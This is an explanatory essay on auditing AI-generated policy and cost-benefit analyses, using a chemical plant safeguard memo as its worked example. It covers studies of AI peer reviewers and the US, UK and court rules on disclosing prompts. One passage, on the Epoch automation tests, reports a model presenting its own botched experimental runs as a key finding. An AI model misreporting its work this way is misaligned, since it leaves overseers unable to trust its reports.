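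When an LLM measures something by reading documents, the auditor can correct its errors as well as detect them. Ludwig and colleagues recommend a validation sample, a small random set that an expert also reads. Suppose an LLM reads 2,000 failure reports from similar plants and attributes 6% of the failures to a shared cause. An engineer reads 200 other reports drawn at random from the same pool and finds a shared cause in 22 of them, or 11%. In those 200, the LLM flags 13, or 6.5%. The corrected estimate is the LLM's figure plus its average error:

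6% + (11% − 6.5%) = 10.5%

The correction raises the estimate of β from the LLM's 6% to 10.5%, which changes the advice. With $500 million of harm per release, the fourth safeguard is worth its cost when β is above about 8%. If the LLM's 13 flags include 12 of the engineer's 22 and one false alarm, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the engineer's 200 reports alone. The LLM's readings add information even though it misses almost half the cases. The 95% interval still runs from about 7% to 14%, so the data don't quite rule out a β below 8%.

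A validation sample can only bring the LLM's answers closer to the expert's. It doesn't help if the expert is wrong too, or if no expert can observe the quantity, such as the harm from an accident that hasn't happened.

### The plant memo after the audit

The table shows the yearly benefit of the fourth safeguard, in millions of dollars, under each combination of assumptions. "Other harm" is the $300 million per release for injuries, evacuation and closure. The 2% and 10% failure rates are roughly the lowest and highest consistent with six failures in 120 tests. Bold figures exceed the safeguard's $4 million cost, which reverses the memo's advice.

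| How the safeguards fail | Deaths at $10m each | Deaths at $14.2m each | Deaths at $10m, plus other harm | Deaths at $14.2m, plus other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 5% each (the memo) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Independently, 10% each | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| β = 0.1, 2% each | 0.76 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| β = 0.1, 5% each | 1.9 | 2.7 | **4.8** | **5.6** |
| β = 0.1, 10% each | **4.1** | **5.8** | **10.2** | **11.9** |
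| β = 0.1, 5% each, fourth shares the cause | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.02 after rewiring, 5% each | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Always together, 5% each (upper bound) | **19** | **27** | **48** | **55** |

If the existing safeguards fail independently, a fourth is not justified, whatever the other values in the table. If they can fail from a common cause, the answer depends on the failure rate and on the other harm, but not on which of the two official-looking values of a life is used. If the fourth safeguard would share the weakness of the existing ones, it is a waste of money in every column.

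Changing the memo's assumptions one at a time reverses the advice only at the extreme bound. But such tests cover few of the possible combinations of assumptions, as Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010. If you scale ten uncertain inputs so that their ranges form a ten-dimensional cube, every one-at-a-time test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills only 0.25% of the cube's volume.

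A table like this is a small multiverse analysis, a method Sara Steegen and colleagues named in 2016. The analyst lists the defensible options at each decision point, runs every combination and reports all the results, so readers can see which choices the conclusion depends on. Because the auditor chooses the rows, having ten of the 32 figures in bold doesn't make the safeguard 31% likely to be worthwhile, and adding three more versions of independence would make the bold figures look rare. Thomas and colleagues consider this kind of robustness check inadequate against p-hacking for much the same reason. The check works better when both sides in the dispute can add rows.

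Some of the bold figures are also fragile. False alarms costing $1 million a year would undo both the 4.8 and the 4.1. The 95% effectiveness hardly mattered in step 2, but it matters here, because at β = 0.1 and $500 million of harm the safeguard isn't worthwhile if it catches fewer than about 79% of releases.

The memo never considered rewiring to separate the power supplies. With the other harm included and lives valued at $10 million, this would reduce the expected loss by about $4 million a year. Buying the fourth safeguard instead, at β = 0.1, would reduce it by $4.8 million but cost $4 million. Rewiring is the better choice if it costs less than about $3.1 million a year, and once it is done, the fourth safeguard is no longer worth buying. The council should get an electrician's quote before it votes on either option.

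### Can AI do the auditing?

AI reviewers have become good at finding errors that are visible on the page. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested them on policy evaluations, the closest match to a policy memo, in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026). The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, caught around 30% of errors. By February 2026 the best reviewer caught five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. Those rates are for papers with a single error of a type listed in the researchers' own classification. The detection rate falls when a paper has several errors, and the reviewers' stated confidence is too unreliable for people to use in deciding when to skip their own check.

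In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Older models and the number of errors per paper may have lowered these scores. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining all the systems' findings raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

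The plant memo's worst faults are omissions too. It leaves out the shared power supply, the evacuation and the rewiring option, so an AI reviewer given only the text may find nothing to object to. The reviewer might well raise common-cause failure as a standard engineering caution, but nothing in the text shows that these safeguards share a power supply.

Tools help an AI reviewer with calculations more than with judgment. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. On the astrophysics papers, letting Claude work as an agent that could run code raised its detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91%, and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. Its detection of general problems, such as a result that doesn't fit the stated method, went from 58% to 56%. The choice of model mattered most, with detection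 rates varying by about 50 percentage points across three leading models given the same prompt.

False alarms also take up an auditor's time. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems on papers without planted errors, while Litvak didn't measure them. Flags also vary in importance. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an LLM rerun the calculations in 4,452 published replication packages, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. This suggests that human-made analyses need auditing just as much, but someone still has to separate the misprints from the mistakes that change a conclusion.

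How much comfort should a clean report give? Suppose 30% of memos contain a serious error, and an AI reviewer catches 71% of those while wrongly rejecting 10% of sound memos. The chance that a memo it passes has a serious error is

0.3 × 0.29 / (0.3 × 0.29 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 12%

With 99% detection, it would be about 0.5%. Passing the review provides no reassurance about types of error that the reviewer never catches.

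Adding a person to an AI review doesn't automatically fix its flaws. In a study in *PNAS*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI assistance gave people checking published research no measurable advantage, and that people who used it found fewer major errors. The result may not hold for the newest models, but it fits the worry that reviewers who start from an AI's list look mainly at what is on it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that human and AI reviewers objected to largely different paragraphs of the same papers, so it seems better for auditors to write down their own objections before reading the AI's.

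A model also shouldn't be the final judge of its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests in which models did tasks from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models met the standard for employees. If an engineer's critique and the plant memo disagree, someone other than the model that wrote the memo should decide which is right.

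Before relying on an AI reviewer, an auditor can test it by planting errors in a copy of the document. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers to see how many its checker caught, and had people verify how many of the errors it flagged in published papers were real. For the plant memo, the auditor might change a unit, swap two figures and delete the sentence about the supplier's quote. A reviewer that finds the first two errors but misses the deletion is suitable for step 3 but not step 5.

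### What an audit costs

A full audit of the plant memo might take roughly 30 hours. An engineer would spend perhaps 12 of those hours tracing power supplies and maintenance routines. Checking the inputs, consulting people about missing effects and testing the model on known cases would take about four or five hours each. The records, arithmetic, values and reruns would take about five hours in total. At $100 an hour, the audit would cost $3,000. If the memo took as much time and money as one of the analyses by Miao and colleagues (15 minutes and $1.68), the audit would take 120 times as long and cost about 1,800 times as much.

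AI will make some of this auditing cheaper. In Litvak's test, a GPT-5.5 review cost about 30 cents per paper, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the lowest cost of catching half the errors in a paper fell about 90-fold within a year. But the plant memo passes most of the checks that AI makes cheap. Auditing it still takes the engineer's 12 hours and the conversations with residents. The gap between the cost of producing an analysis and the cost of auditing it will probably widen, since production keeps getting cheaper and much of the auditing doesn't.

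A $3,000 audit is a small expense for this decision, since the fourth safeguard costs that much every seven hours. But a parish council that receives ten AI-written submissions on a bus shelter can't spend 300 hours auditing them.

A reader with one hour should skip to steps 4 and 5. The bounds and the break-even formula need only a calculator and the numbers in the memo, and they are enough to show that the memo's advice depends on whether the safeguards share a weakness. The next step is to call the plant and ask what power source each safeguard uses.

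## Who could require an audit

Anyone can ask for the prompts and discarded runs behind an AI-written analysis, but most authors are free to refuse. A few institutions can require an author to show how they arrived at a number. These institutions' rules mostly predate LLMs, so they cover data, methods and reasons but seldom mention prompts.

### US agencies

Suppose a federal agency relied on the plant memo to repeal a rule that requires a fourth safeguard at 50 similar plants. The repeal would save the plants $200 million a year. *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, defines a rule as economically significant if its effect reaches $100 million a year. The agency would therefore have to produce a full cost-benefit analysis.

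The manual for that analysis is still the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which President Trump ordered back into force in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). As of late June 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, listed no later memorandum on the circular.

The 2003 circular requires agencies to state their assumptions, methods and data clearly enough for a qualified outsider to see how they developed their estimates. It also requires a formal probability analysis for rules with effects above a billion dollars a year (OMB, 2003). The 50-plant repeal would fall below that level, though a repeal covering more than 250 plants would not. Even a formal analysis could repeat the memo's mistake of treating the failures as independent.

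The circular doesn't exempt a figure because a model supplied it. An agency that wrote "5%" would have to explain that number, and saying that a model estimated it would be a poor explanation. But the circular is only guidance, and outsiders can't sue to enforce it. It was already in force when EPA stopped putting a dollar value on statistical lives.

**White House review.** The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reads significant rules before the public does and can return them to the agency. Since April 2025, its review has also covered independent regulatory agencies, under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). An OIRA analyst could ask the agency for the prompts, the transcript and the number of runs, and an agency that wants its rule approved has good reason to comply. OIRA is therefore the best-placed auditor in the US government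 on paper, but it works for the president whose policy the rule carries out. OMB's memoranda in this period include several on AI and one on speeding up the review of deregulatory actions, but none has a title about AI in regulatory analysis.

The **Information Quality Act**, passed in 2000, lets people ask an agency to correct information it has published. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing* (2002), which implements the law, sets higher standards for more important information. E&E News reported that in 2019 OMB gave agencies 120 days to answer requests, required them to share their responses with OMB, and let requesters appeal. According to the National Academies' *Ensuring the Quality of Data Disseminated by the Federal Government* (2003), the requester has to prove the error. This is hard to do when a number has no stated source.

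According to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *OMB Improves Implementation of the Data Quality Act*, the 2019 memo also says that if an agency used "a specialized set of computer code", it should make the code public. Someone challenging the plant memo could argue that a prompt is equivalent to code, since it specifies what the model should calculate. The agency could answer that a sentence in English isn't code. The challenger would have trouble getting a judge to decide, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that the law gives outsiders no enforceable right to correct information. *Senate Report 118-284* describes a bill from the previous Congress that would have strengthened the system by explicitly applying the quality standards to rules and requiring agencies to publish the critical facts behind them.

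Peer review rules have a similar gap. OMB (2005) requires qualified specialists to review important scientific information before the government releases it. The requirement exempts cost-benefit analyses that go through White House review, but not the data and models they use. An AI model's estimate of the failure rate might therefore need peer review even though the memo that used it did not.

**Public comment.** Before an agency makes or repeals a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, let anyone respond, and answer the significant comments. Federal courts have also required agencies to publish the technical studies they rely on. In 2008 one court faulted the Federal Communications Commission for releasing staff studies with parts blacked out. A commenter could argue that an LLM transcript is the same kind of document, but the agency might call it an internal draft.

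Commenters can correct a hidden assumption without access to any of these records. If an electrician writes that the three safeguards at one plant run off the same cabinet, that supplies the fact the memo lacked, and the agency has to respond. When the GAO surveyed 52 federal offices that write rules, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

The electrician's comment could still be overlooked if a model reads the comments too. In *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, Skerry describes SweetREX, a tool by a DOGE associate that could pick rules to eliminate, draft the proposals, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rules. The agency would decide whether a person had to approve the results. Skerry, who works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the plan, notes that it is unclear whether anyone has used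 the tool.

A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency didn't reach it by reasoning. In the leading case, in 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags, partly because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that repealed the safeguard rule without considering separate power supplies would be open to the same objection, especially if a commenter had suggested them.

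Courts also judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule. If someone sued, the agency couldn't defend the rule with a new, better justification from a model. But judges normally see only the official record, which leaves out most internal drafts and discussion and might leave out prompts as well. The Supreme Court looked beyond that record in 2019, when it found that the Commerce Department's stated reason for a citizenship question on the census was contrived, but that was unusual. A court could strike down the repeal for ignoring the shared cabinet without learning that an LLM had done the multiplication.

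### Treating the model as a junior employee

None of these rules sets out how officials should check an LLM's work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026), published by Harvard Law School in April, proposes that agencies supervise a model much as they supervise a junior employee. Staff would check every output, more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm. They would ask the model for counterarguments and avoid prompts that contain the desired conclusion. Reviewers would see the prompts along with the answer, so they could tell whether someone had steered the model. An agency would generate no more text than its staff have time to check, a limit that the Transportation Department's plan to produce drafts in 20 minutes would quickly exceed.

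Ascher's strictest rule is that agencies shouldn't use an LLM where checking its answer takes about as much work as doing the analysis. A lawyer can check whether a model has read one court case correctly, but would find it harder to check whether a rule fits every relevant precedent. The plant memo as a whole would probably fail this test, because most of the 30 hours spent auditing it went into finding out how the plant works, which a human analyst would have had to do anyway. The arithmetic and a search for published failure rates would pass, because someone can check either in minutes.

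Agreement between runs of one model adds little confidence because the runs share most of their errors. This limits Ascher's recommendation to run a prompt several times and have more confidence when the answers agree. Ascher presents the recommendations as provisional and doesn't claim that courts could enforce them.

### An expert witness's prompts

Courts have more power over an expert witness than over a commenter, because opposing lawyers can demand the expert's documents and question the expert under oath. A 2026 trial in Texas showed how much this can reveal. In 2020, a gas explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Homeowners sued several companies, including 3M, which they accused of failing to service the factory's gas detectors properly. 3M hired an expert named Autenrieth to write a report on its conduct.

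Lawyers questioning Autenrieth before the trial paused for three hours so that he could collect his ChatGPT logs, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). The logs ran to 350 pages. In one prompt, he asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault" (Koebler, *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*, 2026). In another, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

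3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand and asked how he had used AI. He admitted that most of the report came from ChatGPT but stood by his credentials, Irish Legal News reported. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded the plaintiffs $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

The verdict doesn't show that the prompts decided the case, since the jury also heard evidence about the detectors. The logs show that the 0% was an instruction rather than a finding, which a reader of the finished report could not have known. Asking a model to "assess 3M's share of the fault" might have produced similar paragraphs, so a reader would need to see the prompt to know which request was made.

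Access to such logs isn't guaranteed elsewhere. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protect an expert's draft reports, so an expert in a federal case could argue that some chats were drafts. Experts who know lawyers can obtain their logs may also word their prompts more carefully, which would make the logs less revealing without making the reports more honest.

The accounting body AICPA & CIMA describes an earlier New York case in which a judge rejected an expert's estimate of what a trust had lost by selling a house in the Bahamas late. The judge criticised the expert for checking his figures with Microsoft Copilot, and the expert couldn't recall his prompts. The court asked Copilot on three computers what a $250,000 investment in a particular fund would have grown to, and got three answers between about $948,000 and about $951,000. The 0.3% difference hardly matters to the dispute, but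 the calculation has one right answer, which a spreadsheet would have given every time.

According to Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, the penalties range from a mild admonishment to exclusion of all of the expert's testimony, which can end a case that depends on it.

### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. If the expert relied on an LLM, its contribution must meet the same standards. The rule doesn't clearly apply when nobody claims expertise. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

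Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to such output. If residents sued after a release and the company offered the plant memo without an engineer to defend it, the company would have to show that the memo's method was reliable. The rule wouldn't have changed the 3M case, which was in a Texas court and involved an expert. It also wouldn't cover a memo sent to a regulator or council.

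The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules took public comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the objections. Trial lawyers feared that "machine-generated" would cover routine evidence such as location data and security footage. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford experts on AI systems. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the rule, thought Rule 702 was enough. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

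The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded in May with a narrower draft. It covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof would do, such as convincing validation tests. The explanatory note lists questions for the judge that overlap with several steps of an audit:

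- whether the inputs were good enough
- whether anyone had validated the process in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the other side have had access to it

A bare LLM memo would probably fail on the second point alone, because nobody has tested models' estimates of how often chemical plants have catastrophic releases.

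The committee didn't send this draft forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect until more than three years later. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose work Legal Theory Blog describes, proposes using the hearsay rules instead. The committee doubts that those rules apply, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model.

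Ontario may act sooner. Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, that the province's draft civil rules cover AI-generated evidence and that the text was due that month.

### Britain's Aqua Book and the CRAFT principles

An expensive mistake led the British government to write the Aqua Book, its guide to checking its own models. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding errors in how it had calculated the financial guarantees that bidders had to provide. The government then reviewed the models that departments relied on, and the Treasury published the guide in 2015.

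The Aqua Book assigns different people to commission an analysis, carry it out and check its quality, with more checking when more is at stake. The analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, open about its uncertainty and robust. If a British department had produced the plant memo, "grounded in reality" would be the most useful requirement, because it gives the person checking quality a reason to have the wiring inspected. "Repeatable" is harder to satisfy with an LLM, since answers vary between runs and companies retire old models. A department could satisfy it by keeping the transcript and reporting how much the answers vary across repeated runs.

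The government's 2025 *AI Playbook* adds that officials should keep meaningful human control over AI at the right stages. British departments also have to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A tool that scores benefit claims clearly needs a record, but a civil servant's single conversation with a chatbot about valve failures probably doesn't. Like Circular A-4, these documents apply to the government's own analysis, not to what companies and campaigners submit.

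*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, published in July 2026 by three researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, sets out five principles that can apply in any country but bind no government: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, policymakers should remain able to do the work without the model, check its claims against original sources and add perspectives underrepresented in its training data. A named person should answer for each decision the model contributed to. Disclosure should increase as the model's role moves from polishing the language to supplying the substance, so a memo that cites a failure rate produced by a model would need much more than a line of acknowledgement.

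The guidelines end by disclosing their own use of an LLM, which helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted a table and assisted with the final edit. The researchers say they verified every factual claim. This is more disclosure than most policy documents offer, and it is enough for a short set of principles. It would not be enough for the plant memo, because it doesn't name the model or include any prompts, so an auditor could not rerun the request.

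### Think tanks, lobbyists and forum posts

An outsider who publishes an AI-made estimate has no general duty to explain it. Rinehart voluntarily posted the transcripts behind the compliance estimates. If the American Enterprise Institute had published only the totals, nobody could have traced the double-counted decade. Someone who posts a calculation on an online forum has even less obligation to explain it, although commenters sometimes check the sums within hours.

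Academic journals have the strictest requirements. Many, including *Nature* and *Science*, refuse to list an AI as an author and require researchers to disclose how they used one. The American Economic Association also checks data and code before it publishes a paper. Policies like this let Schwartz and colleagues have an LLM rerun thousands of published studies. But even a complete replication package contains only the analysis the researchers chose to report.

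News organisations mostly regulate their own staff. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. A reporter who follows that rule will still pass on an AI-generated figure if a think tank's press release includes it without mentioning AI.

Legislatures' disclosure rules focus more on who is paying than on how figures are calculated. Private witnesses before committees of the US House of Representatives must disclose related federal grants and money from foreign governments, and registered lobbyists must report their clients and spending. Neither group has to explain how it arrived at a figure. Lying to Congress can be a crime, but repeating a chatbot's bad estimate in good faith isn't.

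A committee or council could go further without a new law by refusing to consider any AI-assisted estimate submitted without its prompts, transcript and a signed statement of how many runs the author made. The statement would be hard to verify, but signing a false one is riskier than staying silent. The requirement might discourage residents who write their own letters with a chatbot's help, while companies could have their lawyers fill in the form. Applying it only to submissions that contain a numerical estimate, and only when the money at stake exceeds a set amount, would avoid most of this problem.

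### Broughel and Caputo

The economist James Broughel (2026) thinks agencies will use AI mainly to defend decisions they have already made. If he is right, better disclosure would accomplish little. His *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* replies to an essay by Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Caputo argued that AI could improve how bureaucracies perceive, reason, decide and remember, and could open their reasoning to scrutiny.

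Broughel objects that Caputo describes what agencies could produce with AI but not what officials want. If officials' incentives stay the same, they will produce more polished justifications for the same decisions. Broughel adds that Caputo's hope assumes "the reasoning an agency displays formally is the reasoning it actually used". An agency could have a model write a thorough analysis supporting the option it already prefers, even with every page open to inspection.

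Broughel also expects AI to weaken public comment. A detailed technical comment used to be a sign that the writer had something at stake. Once anyone can produce one with almost no effort, agencies may discount them all, and people who know the subject will have less reason to write. The electrician's letter about the shared cabinet would then be one of thousands that sound equally expert. Fake comments were a problem before LLMs. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fabricated.

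In his response to Broughel's article, Caputo accepts that more capable AI might not bring accountability and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could itself change officials' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. Officials would have a reason to choose better assumptions if they expected outsiders to test each one with many AI models.

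The two therefore disagree mainly about whether outside scrutiny will change what officials do. EPA's vehicle emissions repeal supports Broughel's view, since the agency went ahead even though one scenario in its own analysis showed a net loss. But that is only one case, and EPA's legal argument didn't depend on the numbers. In support of Caputo's view, even a small charity can now afford an AI reviewer. But such reviewers can't examine prompts and discarded runs that an agency keeps to itself, so his argument depends on disclosure that current US rules don't clearly require.

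A direct test would be to take 20 rules with AI-assisted analyses, rerun each analysis many times with neutral prompts and the agency's own data, and check whether the published figure falls on the side of the reruns' median that favours the agency's choice. If agencies weren't selecting favourable results, about half the figures would fall on that side. Sixteen or more would do so by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so that result would support Broughel, though not conclusively, because an agency's specialists may know things that the reruns miss.

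Evidence for Caputo would have to show that scrutiny changed agencies' decisions and not just their explanations. Researchers could count the errors that outsiders found with AI, then check how often the agency changed the rule rather than only rewriting the preamble. They could also compare predicted with actual costs for rules written before and after an agency adopted AI. More accurate analyses would support Caputo's optimism, while analyses that were only longer would support Broughel's prediction. Actual costs take years to appear, and agencies seldom go back to measure them.
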